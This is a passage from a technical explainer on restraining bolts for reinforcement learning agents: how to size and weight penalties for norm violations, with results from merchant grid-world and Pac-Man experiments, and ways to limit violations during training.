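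A merchant that stalls until the episode ends gets the same payment five steps later and earns nothing from the task, so no positive *R* makes stalling the better choice. Stalling for a while and then selling the ore is also worse, since it delays every reward. The end-of-episode payment therefore removes the conflict too. This conclusion follows from the paper's numbers, but Neufeld and colleagues did not train the merchant with such a bolt.

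The table compares the policies at γ = 0.9. The end payment arrives at step 10 for the two policies that reach the market and at step 15 for stalling.

| Policy | No bolt | 50 per step | 110 per step | Penalty of 110 | 200 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.4 | 401.0 | 791.8 | 75.4 | 145.1 |
| Cut wood | 143.0 | 435.9 | 787.3 | 70.9 | 143.0 |
| Stall | −10.3 | 386.8 | 863.2 | −10.3 | 30.9 |

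A constraint reward given at the end of the episode is harder to set than a penalty. It has to be larger the longer the episode continues after the temptation. If the gain at the tree were still 103.14 but the end reward were 50 steps away, *R* would have to exceed 20,000. A large end reward can also make the agent hurry to finish. If the bandits ended the episode after 5 failed attempts instead of 15, and *R* were above about 434, the merchant would do best to let them do so, because it would receive the reward at step 5 instead of step 10.

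The merchant also loses the whole reward for compliance once it cuts down one tree, so the bolt gives it no reason to spare the next. A penalty with a resetting automaton applies to every tree the merchant cuts down.

### Penalties that are too small

A penalty can be too small even when it is much larger than the gain, because the agent may be choosing between actions that differ only slightly in their chance of a violation. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 points of reward and raises the chance of a violation from 1% to 2%. If the penalty is *p* points, the expected penalty rises by only 0.01*p*, so the agent takes the shortcut unless *p* is above 500.

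In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) studied the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the chance of ending in an unsafe state, regardless of the task's rewards. In their simplest example, the agent loses a point for each ordinary step, and the unsafe state is closer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also one point, the agent heads there to stop losing points. In the deterministic version, the agent walks to the goal only if the penalty exceeds 2.

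Their general formula multiplies the range of the task rewards by *D*/*C*, where *D* is the longest expected time to the end of an episode and *C* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. The formula shows why long episodes and random environments need larger penalties, but it is hard to use as printed because *C* is the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. If two different policies are equally safe, *C* is zero and the penalty is infinite.

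### Penalties that are too large

In theory, an author could avoid these problems by choosing a very large penalty. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that this works for deterministic systems in which failure ends the run and, once unavoidable, happens within a bounded time. For every such system, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is the one with the highest task reward among the policies that never fail.

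The theorem concerns optimal policies, but an agent still has to find one. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. In a Q-table with a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a penalty of 1,000 lowers an entry by 100 in one update. If the violation was a rare accident, the agent needs about 44 more visits to bring the entry within one point of its earlier value, and it may avoid the action for most of that time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties for stepping into lava lengthened training in a grid world where the agent slips a quarter of the time.

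The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) tried 100 penalties between 50 and 5,000 for breaking the rule that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. As the penalty rose, violations and the game score both fell and then levelled off. The score fell mostly because the agents ate fewer ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. An unrestrained agent eats almost four per game. They selected a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the reward for a ghost, and the agents still won most of their games. They chose it for the best overall result, so a smaller penalty might also have been enough.

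Penalties did much more damage in *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can pick up unstated social norms. An agent earned 10 for each advance towards its goal, and lost 20 for breaking the norm and 5 for a collision. Adding the two penalties cut task completion from 100% to 10.7% of episodes for agents with one kind of network, and from 98.3% to 16.0% for agents with another. The share of episodes in which agents both completed the task and followed the norm rose only slightly, from 6.7% to 8.0% and from 8.7% to 12.7% respectively. The experiment removed both penalties together, so their effects can't be separated. These agents also had no automaton state to track their status under the rule. A bolted agent has that advantage, but it could have the same difficulty when the rule depends on facts it can't observe.

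### Penalties that come too late

Discounting shrinks a delayed penalty. A penalty that comes 50 steps after the decision has to be 194 times the gain to offset it when γ = 0.9, but only 1.65 times when γ = 0.99. Massiani and colleagues likewise find that the sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, so an agent that discounts heavily may need an extremely large one.

Delayed penalties usually come from obligations with deadlines. One of the Pac-Man rules requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and the bolt penalizes a failure to do so only at that point. Agents trained on screen images learned to follow this rule when it was the only one. When Neufeld and colleagues combined it with the rule against eating ghosts, training from images failed to produce good policies. They attribute this to the delay, which makes it hard for the agent to connect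 the penalty with the earlier decision. A larger penalty compensates for discounting but doesn't make that connection easier to learn.

Alcaraz avoids the discounting by learning separate value estimates for the norms with γ = 1, which is possible because the episodes are finite. The task estimates keep their own discount factor. With no discounting of the norm rewards, an end reward just above 103.14 would be enough at the merchant's tree, however far away the market was.

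### Bounding the largest gain

The bolt's designer needs an upper bound on how much reward an agent could gain from any violation. The following procedure starts with a crude bound and tightens it. It assumes one rule, one penalty per violation, and an agent that can always obey. Setting competing penalties for several rules takes more care.

1. **Find the longest delay.** Let *d* be the largest number of steps between a decision that makes a violation unavoidable and the resulting charge. Rewriting the rule so that the charge comes sooner may be easier than compensating for the delay.
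2. **Bound the gain by the range of rewards.** From any point on, the best and worst possible totals of task reward differ by at most (*r*max − *r*min)/(1 − γ), where *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step (counting zero, if episodes can end). A penalty above (*r*max − *r*min)/((1 − γ)γ^*d*) is therefore enough if the agent's choice determines whether a violation happens.
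3. **Tighten the bound in a simulator.** Train one agent without the bolt, and another in a copy of the simulator where the forbidden actions are disabled. At every state where a violation is possible, subtract the second agent's value from the first's. The largest difference bounds the gain, and dividing it by γ^*d* gives the penalty.
4. **Allow for chance and missed detections.** Divide the result by the smallest increase in the probability of a violation that the agent could choose to accept. Then divide by the sensor's lowest detection rate in any situation the agent can bring about. The second division is what raised the penalty for beer served from behind to 40.
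5. **Add a margin and train.** If the trained agent still breaks the rule, look for a larger gain or a blind spot before raising the penalty. If it stops doing the task, try a smaller penalty and check that it can tell how to comply.

For the merchant, the rewards range from −50 to 200, so step 2 gives a penalty of 2,500. Step 3 compares the values at the tree, which are 156.3 for a merchant that cuts wood and 53.1 for one that cannot. The difference is the 103.1 given earlier, about a twenty-fourth of the crude bound from step 2.

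The bound in step 2 adapts a result by Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They assume that a violation ends the task and that the agent then loses *C* at every step forever, and they prove that the agent avoids violations if

*C* > (*r*max − *r*min)/γ^*H* − *r*max

where *H* plays the part of *d*. The equivalent single charge is *C*/(1 − γ). A bolted agent can go on earning after a violation, so its penalty has to cover up to *r*max/(1 − γ) more, which gives the bound in step 2. Thomas and colleagues recalculate *C* after each episode from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. A bolt could do the same if it had access to the task rewards, although the bound isn't reliable until the agent has come across the extremes.

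Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the agent's own value estimates in a similar way. Their algorithm keeps track of the highest and lowest values seen and sets the penalty to at least the difference. In a random environment the penalty keeps growing as accidents lower the estimates. This needs no model of the environment, but the bolt would have to read the agent's internal estimates, which the original design avoids. (Methods for constrained MDPs also adjust a penalty during training, with a permitted level of violations as the target.)

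When the environment is small enough, the designer can compute the minimum penalty exactly. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues computed a minimum of 88.1 for the rule against cutting wood on the full merchant map. The penalty of 100 they had found by trial and error a year earlier was only slightly larger than necessary.

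## Weighting several rules that may conflict

A bolt with several rules needs several penalties, which can work against each other. On the merchant's map, the only way from home to the market crosses a dangerous area. If one rule requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset and another forbids dangerous areas, the merchant has to break one of them, and the penalties determine which. Whoever writes the rules usually knows which rule matters more, but not which penalties would make the merchant prioritize it. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt, in which the rule-writer supplies violation specifications and a ranking, and an algorithm computes the penalties.

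### One value estimate for each rule

The method treats every rule as an objective of its own, alongside the task. With two rules, each step yields three numbers: the task reward, and for each rule a −1 if the agent has just broken it and a 0 otherwise. The agent keeps a separate Q-table for each number and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *r*₁*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *r*₂*Q*₂(*s*, *a*)

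where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the penalties. The best behaviour is the same as if the bolt had subtracted the penalties from a single reward. But *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ now hold plain violation counts (discounted, expected and with a minus sign), and these don't depend on the size of the penalties.

The ranking then defines which policies the agent should learn. They must have the lowest expected discounted count of violations of the top rule, then the lowest count for the second rule among the policies that remain, and so on down the list. Neufeld and colleagues call such a policy a prioritized compliance policy and prove that one always exists. A maximally compliant policy, which has to minimise every count at once, may not exist when the rules conflict. The task reward is used only to choose between policies that tie on every rule.

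### From a ranking to weights

Suppose the merchant has three policies to choose from, and ignore discounting for the moment. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Rich route | 0 | 2 | 90 |

If the deadline ranks above the danger rule, the direct route is the right policy. It has a higher weighted sum than the rich route if 40 − *r*₂ > 90 − 2*r*₂, so the danger penalty *r*₂ must be above 50. It has a higher sum than staying home if 40 − *r*₂ > −*r*₁, so the deadline penalty *r*₁ must be above *r*₂ − 40. The smallest penalties that make the direct route's sum exceed both alternatives by at least one point are *r*₁ = 12 and *r*₂ = 51.

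The higher-ranked rule gets the smaller penalty here because the task reward already gives the merchant a reason to leave home. Adding a safety margin to the penalties is sensible for a single rule, but with two rules it can lead the merchant to break the higher-ranked one. Doubling both penalties, to 24 and 102, would make the direct route worth −62 and staying home worth −24, so the merchant would stay home and miss the deadline. Only the deadline penalty is safe to raise by itself.

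Real problems have far too many policies to list, so the algorithm first narrows them down with convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008). Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return found so far, and repeatedly recalculates it from the values of the possible next states. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of vectors for each state, each listing one policy's return on every objective. An update discounts the vectors of the possible next states, combines them according to the states' probabilities, adds the immediate rewards and merges the sets for the different actions. It then discards every vector that no choice of weights would make the best. The remaining policies form the convex hull.

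The algorithm picks the policy π* that the ranking puts first and finds the weights by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints:

minimise *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ subject to **w** · **V**^π*(*s*) ≥ **w** · **V**^π(*s*) + ε

Here **V** is a policy's vector of returns, **w** is the list of weights (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, 1), and ε is the margin of victory, which was one point in the example. The constraint applies to every state *s* and every other policy π in the hull, and all the weights must be positive.

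The first stage takes the most computation. The hull can contain as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every state of the product MDP. With four actions and 20 states, that is more than a trillion policies. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, which the original bolt does not need. A designer who has these probabilities and has computed the hull could in principle choose the best policy from it without training the agent.

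### What the guarantee covers

Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy maximising the weighted sum under the computed weights is a prioritized compliance policy. From every state, such a policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of the top rule, then the count for the second rule among the policies that achieve this, and so on in rank order. The theorem concerns optimal policies. In a plain-language account, Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld so limit the guarantee to agents that learn optimal behaviour.

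When every episode begins in the same state, the researchers take a shortcut in the implementation and impose the constraints only for that state. This narrows the guarantee to situations that the optimal policy can lead to, where the resulting weights are large enough. If something else puts the agent in a different situation, such as a person carrying a robot to another room, the penalties may be too small.

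Discounting weakens the guarantee because later violations count less, and a strict ranking makes this worse. Suppose the agent cannot avoid breaking the top rule but can delay the violation from step 5 to step 6. With γ = 0.9, the delay lowers the discounted count from 0.59 to 0.53. No lower rule can outweigh that difference under the ranking, so the agent will break the second rule as many times as it takes to gain one step of delay.

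Because later violations are discounted, two distant violations can count for less than one immediate violation. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) trained a merchant on a map with four dangerous areas. After the first, the merchant could enter the second voluntarily or avoid it and be forced through the other two later. It entered the second, which meant fewer violations overall. If the other two areas were far enough away, however, the policy with the lowest discounted count would avoid the second area and break the rule twice instead of once.

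A low expected number of violations also differs from a low probability of any violation. A policy that always breaks a rule exactly once has a lower expected number than one with a 10% chance of breaking it twenty times, even though the second policy usually obeys the rule. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates the two measures for agents with a limit on violations. A suitable limit on the discounted cost also limits the probability of any violation, up to an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1, but the two limits are not equivalent.

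### The merchant's weights

The merchant must reach the market by sunset and should avoid danger, with the deadline ranked higher. Neufeld and colleagues computed penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked rule has the larger penalty, as in the invented example. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area to arrive on time and avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources. With only the danger rule, it circled near its home until the episode ended. Computing the two penalties for this small grid took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory.

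The algorithm can also check the penalties set by hand in 2024 for the contrary-to-duty case, which were 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked. It computes minimums of 2.9 and 67.7, so both hand-set penalties were about 1.75 times as large as necessary. The ranking makes no difference in this case because the merchant can obey the second rule whether or not it has broken the first.

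The danger rule has a minimum penalty of 57.5 in one case and 2.9 in the other, on the same map. This is probably because a merchant who may fight can carry its goods through the second area and collect the extra resources, so the penalty has to outweigh them. If the merchant has to hand over its goods when attacked, the detour is worth little and a small penalty is enough. A penalty computed for one set of rules may therefore be far too small or too large when the author adds or removes another rule.

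### Suspending a rule

Because each rule has its own Q-table, suspending a rule does not require retraining the agent from the beginning. The agent gives the rule a weight of zero when it adds up its estimates, and restores the weight when the rule applies again. In the test, the merchant was not allowed to cut wood, but after 15 steps an exception took effect for a merchant without any wood. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut wood from the second and then cut no more.

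Suspending one rule can make the other weights wrong. If the designer of the contrary-to-duty bolt suspended the duty to hand over goods, a penalty of 2.9 would probably no longer keep the merchant out of the second dangerous area. The designer can solve the linear program again with the suspended rule's weight fixed at zero, which takes much less computation than recomputing the convex hull.

The stored estimates are also limited because they predict what happens if the agent goes on behaving as it did before the change. If the ban on cutting wood is lifted, a merchant standing at a tree will cut it, because its task estimates include the value of the wood. But it may not walk to a more distant tree, because its estimate for walking there is based on leaving that tree alone. A standard result about policy improvement shows that acting on the reweighted estimates is at least as good as keeping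 the old policy, but the agent may still need more training to find the best policy under the new rules.

### The car that stays in the garage

In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues objected to all strict rankings, including the one in their earlier method. Suppose a self-driving car's top rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries none, so a strict ranking keeps the car parked however small the risk and however important the trip. Computing the weights exactly doesn't help, because the weights are chosen to enforce the supplied ranking. If a trip is worth one point and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the algorithm sets the collision penalty above a million points.

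*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) had already described an agent that behaved like this. The agent applied the ranking directly, without weights. It estimated violations and task performance separately, kept only the actions with the best violation estimate, and chose among them by the task estimate. This method doesn't require choosing a penalty size, because doubling every penalty leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

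The rule was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. On a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, the ranked and weighted agents learned the same policy. Both won 82% of games and ate 0.14 ghosts per game, while an unrestrained agent won 68.5% and ate 0.85. In a larger maze, two ghosts could trap Pac-Man so that it had to eat one. The ranked agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not break the rule. The weighted agent kept playing, won 92% of its games and ate about one ghost every 30 games, compared with 1.7 ghosts per game without the rule.

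A strict ranking can be rational. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such rankings from axioms of rational choice and identifies when no single reward function can represent an agent's preferences. It also shows that an agent with ranked objectives still has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The merchant's ranking caused no trouble because its world was predictable enough to tell for certain which actions would break a rule. But when every useful action carries some risk, a strict ranking gives the wrong answer for nearly anyone who wants the car to be used at all.

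There are several ways to relax a strict ranking. The agent in the 2022 paper could use a threshold, so that all actions with fewer than, say, 0.01 expected violations count as equally good. Its Pac-Man stood still when the threshold was zero. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) works through the ranking on a product with an automaton and, at each rank, keeps every action within a small tolerance ε of the best. The agent can use this tolerance at every step, so many small concessions may add up to a large one. Tulcan's *Built to Behave* (2026) uses a bolt that permits a violation when the human values behind the rule justify it.

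### Scoring the trained agents

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) relax the ranking by letting the author score finished policies. They train agents with many combinations of penalties, observe how each agent behaves, and keep the penalties whose agents score highest. The score is

ζ = *E*[*G*/*r*max] + Σ *b*^*w*(*i*) · *E*[*f*ᵢ]

where *G* is the task return and *r*max the highest possible one. The term *f*ᵢ is 1 if the agent never breaks rule *i* and 0 if it breaks it as often as possible. The number *w*(*i*) is the rule's rank, with higher numbers for more important rules, and two rules may share a rank. The base *b* determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. The researchers cite a 1983 theorem by Sherali and Soyster, by which a large enough *b* reproduces the strict ranking. They deliberately choose a smaller one.

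The base *b* determines how much risk of breaking a rule a better task score can justify. Suppose the car's collision rule has rank 1 and a completed trip earns the full task score of 1. Driving with a collision probability *p* then scores 1 + *b*(1 − *p*), and staying in the garage scores *b*, so driving scores higher whenever *p* is below 1/*b*. With *b* = 10, the value used for Pac-Man, a trip with a 9% chance of a collision would score higher than staying in the garage. A rule this serious needs a much larger *b* or a higher rank.

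A single violation lowers *f*ᵢ by less when the agent has more chances to break the rule. The drop is 0.001 if the agent could break the rule 1,000 times in an episode, and 1 if it could break the rule only once. An author who wants the first violation of a rule that applies often to count heavily has to change the formula.

The researchers ran 100 trials for each set of rules, using a search program that chooses new penalties based on earlier results. Each trial trained five agents and tested each for 1,000 games. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with runs that long takes about 2,500 core-hours. Unlike convex hull value iteration, the exact method, this search works in larger environments and needs no transition probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee the best possible penalties. On the merchant's map, where the researchers could compare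 the two methods, the search found different weights that led to the same policy.

### Pac-Man under six sets of rules

The Pac-Man maze measures 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two randomly moving ghosts, one blue and one orange. The agent gets 10 points for each food pellet, 500 for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each step. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten in that time adds 200 points. The highest possible score is 1,795.

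The researchers combined four norms into six sets. One norm forbids eating ghosts, another permits eating the blue one as an exception, and a third requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The last is a contrary-to-duty norm that requires Pac-Man to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

They trained agents with two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-table with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Both kinds of agent received 83 game features and the automaton states as input. The results below are averages over 20 trained agents, each tested for 10,000 games. A missed deadline means the score reached 100 before Pac-Man ate a ghost.

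| Rules | Algorithm | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
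| Eat a ghost early | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Eat a ghost early | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one early | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one early | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Eat only blue ghosts, and eat one early | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Eat only blue ghosts, and eat one early | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one early and then lose a turn | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
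| Eat no ghosts, but eat one early and then lose a turn | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

(In the rows without rules, the ghost count includes both colours.)

When the ban on eating ghosts was the only rule, violations almost disappeared. The DQN agent's score fell by 621 points, less than the 742 points the unrestrained agent earned from ghosts. The restrained agent made up part of the loss by winning more games.

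The rules conflict in the sets that forbid eating any ghost but also require eating one before reaching 100 points. The requirement ranks higher, so the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost before that deadline. PPO came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in 4% of games. The DQN agent missed the deadline in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining half or more, it must have finished without eating a ghost or reaching 100 points. Ending a game that early avoids both penalties, and this agent won only 18% of its games.

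The comparison somewhat favours PPO, because the researchers used PPO to search for this rule set's penalties, then reused them for DQN. But DQN had also done much worse in preliminary runs with hand-set penalties. It recovered to 77% when the researchers added the duty to give up a turn and used penalties from a separate search. PPO broke that duty about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never did.

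The permission to eat blue ghosts shows whether an agent can tell the ghosts apart. DQN agents under this rule ate 1.9 blue ghosts per game, about as many as unrestrained agents, while PPO agents ate only 0.7. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had more trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. The weighted agent of 2022 had an extreme form of this problem in the larger maze. Its features counted nearby ghosts but did not record their colours, so it kept avoiding both ghosts after the researchers permitted it to eat one. Once it had a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.81 permitted ghosts and 0.02 forbidden ones per game.

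Agents can also learn some of the rules from screen images, although this training failed for the combined rule sets. The researchers trained DQN agents on pairs of shrunken greyscale frames, again with the automaton states as extra inputs. When banned from eating any ghosts, these agents ate about one ghost in 1,100 games and won 88% of them. When allowed to eat blue ghosts, they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as the agents with ready-made features, because edible ghosts turn very pale and their colours are hard to tell apart. When the only rule was to eat a ghost early, the image-based agents missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, although the best of them missed it in 7% and won 86%.

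Two competing methods correct an agent's decisions with a planner, which needs an abstract model of the game. Under the full ban, agents using these methods ate 0.06 and 0.19 forbidden ghosts per game, many times more than agents with the restraining bolt. When blue ghosts were permitted, the difference was small, with 0.03 and 0.05 for the planner methods and 0.02 and 0.05 for bolt agents trained with PPO and DQN. The bolt agents trained on more games, but each training step took less computation.

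To see the effect of *b*, the researchers took the trials for the rule set "eat only blue ghosts, and eat one early" and recalculated which penalties would have won under other values of *b*. Pac-Man can obey both rules by eating a blue ghost in time. As *b* rose, the winning agents missed the deadline, the higher-ranked rule, slightly less often, but they broke the lower-ranked rule by eating many more orange ghosts, which also raised their scores.

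The search can miss penalties that reduce violations for a small loss of points. For the same two rules, the researchers also tested a second set of penalties with DQN. Compared with the penalties in the table, it cut missed deadlines from 0.17 to 0.08 per game and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05, but lowered the score by about 40 points. The agent broke both rules less often, so the author would prefer the second set however the two rules were ranked.

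## Limiting violations while the agent learns

Even well-chosen penalties influence an agent only after it has incurred some of them. A model-free agent, such as a Q-learner, cannot predict the effects of its actions, so it has to serve a second drink to learn that the bolt penalises doing so. A Q-table also stores separate values for each state, so the robot may have to repeat the mistake in every position beside the guest.

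Violations continue after the agent has learned which action is best, because it keeps exploring. Suppose one of the four actions available in a state is forbidden, and the agent explores by picking among the four at random 20% of the time, the rate in the 2019 experiments. On each visit to that state, it takes the forbidden action with probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. Over 10,000 visits, that is about 500 violations, even if its preferred action was correct from the first visit.

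A larger penalty doesn't reduce the number of violations during learning, since random exploration chooses actions without using the learned values. *Assured RL* (2020) demonstrates this in a grid world where bumping into a wall counts as a violation. A Q-learner can keep hitting walls even after it has assigned those moves a value of minus infinity. An agent that discarded actions once it learned they were unsafe found the goal about as quickly as the Q-learner, and its violations levelled off.

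Exploring less reduces violations. If the exploration rate at the state is 1/*n* on the *n*th visit, the expected number of exploratory violations in 10,000 visits is 2.4. But the agent also tries each of the other permitted actions only two or three times, which is rarely enough to find out whether one of them is better.

Results depend on how researchers count violations. If the agent in the example visits the risky state once in each of 10,000 episodes, it averages 0.05 violations per episode and commits 500 in total. The finished agent may still commit none once exploration is switched off. Longer training raises the total without changing the rate. The Pac-Man results of Neufeld and colleagues describe finished agents, so they don't show how many ghosts the agents ate while learning. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) similarly separates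 methods that produce a safe policy by the end of learning from those, such as shields, that enforce the rule throughout.

### Training in a simulator

De Giacomo and colleagues offer no guarantee against violations during training, but they keep these violations out of the real world by training the agent in a simulator. The agent and the bolt each observe the simulation through virtual versions of their own sensors, and only the finished policy runs on the real robot. This approach relies on their assumption that the simulator can model every development that matters for the task and the rule.

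If the assumption is wrong, violations can appear after training, when they do harm. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot one point and, in the simulator, leads to a violation once in 1,000 trips. With a penalty of 500 points per violation, the average penalty is half a point per trip, so the trained robot takes the shortcut. If the real floor is more slippery and the violation happens once in 50 trips, the average penalty rises to 10 points, but the robot still takes the shortcut.

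*SPiDR* (2025) links violations on deployment to uncertainty about the gap between simulator and world. It estimates the gap by varying the simulator's settings, and penalises behaviour more heavily where the estimate is large. It transferred policies safely to two real robot tasks. However, a method like this can only account for differences that someone thought to vary. For example, if the guests in a party simulator never change seats, the estimate would not cover real guests who do.

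### Ending the episode at a violation

The 2019 system also resets the episode when the automaton reaches a state from which it can no longer accept. This limits the agent to one permanent failure per episode, but may not reduce its total number of failures. If the agent breaks the rule after 5 steps of each episode, it can fail 20 times in the 100 steps that one full episode would have taken.

Ending the episode also changes what the agent learns about the violation. *ReBound* (2026) describes a driving agent whose Q-learning target leaves out the value of the next state when a collision ends the episode. The agent therefore loses any reward it could have received afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of one point at every later step, it loses 9 points on top of any penalty. If the reward at every later step is minus one point instead, ending the episode avoids a loss of 9 points, which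 is the same incentive that led Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent to the unsafe state.

This hidden penalty can keep the agent from doing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert stops the agent when it goes wrong. The researchers trained a policy by ending the episode at each intervention, with no other reward or penalty. Interventions became rarer, but the policy's success rate collapsed. Their remedy is to end the episode but still include the value of the next state in the update. In a restraining bolt, this would make the penalty set by the bolt's author the only one for a violation. However, this only works if the agent has a sensible value for the state that follows a violation, and it cannot learn one if its episodes always end there.

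Ending the episode at every violation gives the agent no practice in recovering. *CaT* (2024), a method for walking robots, ends the episode only with some probability, which rises with the size of the violation, so the robot can sometimes correct itself. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) found that stopping at every violation made driving skills too hard to learn, and dropped the approach. According to *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), ending episodes early can make learning more efficient by filtering out invalid episodes, but it also confines the agent to a small part of the environment.

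*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simulation running after a violation and multiplies all later rewards by exp(−λ*c*), where *c* is the size of the violation. With λ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, later rewards count for 61% of their value.

Recovering from a violation matters most for contrary-to-duty rules, which apply once another rule has been broken. One example is the merchant's duty to hand over its goods when attacked. If every episode ended when the merchant entered a dangerous area, it would never be attacked and could not learn this duty. The normative bolt resets the automaton after a violation, which lets the episode continue.

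### Estimating the risk before acting

An agent could explore less in states close to a violation and as usual elsewhere. If the exploration rate in the risky state fell from 20% to 2%, the 500 violations would become 50. The agent can't reliably identify risky states from the automaton's state alone. The alcohol rule's automaton is one transition from "broken" throughout the party, so a robot that explored less whenever a violation was one transition away would hardly explore at all. The robot also has to estimate whether its next move could trigger that transition.

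Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, built an agent that makes this estimate. It starts with a rough belief about where its moves lead, and it can read the labels of states up to a fixed distance away. At each step it does the following:

1. It finds the nearby states whose labels would send the automaton into a component from which it can never accept.
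2. For each action, it estimates the probability of entering one of those states within the next few steps, on the assumption that its later moves are the worst available.
3. It rules out every action whose estimated risk reaches a threshold. In an unfamiliar state it considers only the least risky of the remaining actions, and it considers more of them as it gains experience there.
4. It acts and updates its belief about where its moves lead.

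One test used a 20-by-20 grid where a robot's target lay across a bridge surrounded by unsafe cells. Each move had a 15% chance of taking the robot to a random neighbouring cell, but the robot initially believed that its moves always succeeded. Over 500 training episodes, an ordinary learner ended in an unsafe cell 36.5% of the time. The cautious learner never did, and it converged after 170 episodes instead of 500. In a Pac-Man game with four ghosts and more than 80,000 states, caution cut the failure rate over 20,000 training episodes from 52.7% to 10.8%.

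The perfect result on the grid depends partly on tuning. Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the risk threshold at 0.82, close to the 85% chance that a move succeeds, and say that an unknown environment would need a more conservative setting. Their Pac-Man figures are also hard to reconcile. They write that the ordinary learner needed 80,000 episodes to win its first game, but in their results table it wins 47% of 20,000 episodes.

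Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, added an approximate bound on how confident the agent can be that the risk is below a given level. The agent in Hau and Abate's *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also keeps a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, and it chooses each move by simulating possible futures. A cautious version looks one step ahead and takes its second choice if the first is too likely to put the automaton in a permanently failed state.

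They tested this version on a slippery 10-by-10 grid, where the agent had to visit two places in order and avoid unsafe cells. An episode ended at the first violation. The table gives running totals of violations during training, and its last column gives the success rate in separate tests.

| Training episodes | Violations without lookahead | Violations with lookahead | Test success with lookahead |
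|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 34% |
| 20 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 98% |
| 30 | 19.3 | 16.3 | 98% |
| 40 | 21.5 | 18.7 | 99% |

The lookahead reduced total violations by 2.8, or 13%, which is about the size of the spread reported for each figure. Nearly all of the reduction came between episodes 10 and 20. The lookahead made no difference in the first ten episodes, presumably because the agent had not yet learned where its moves led. Between episodes 30 and 40, the cautious agent still broke the rule in about 23% of its training episodes, even though it succeeded in at least 98% of its tests.

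### Starting with data or a fallback policy

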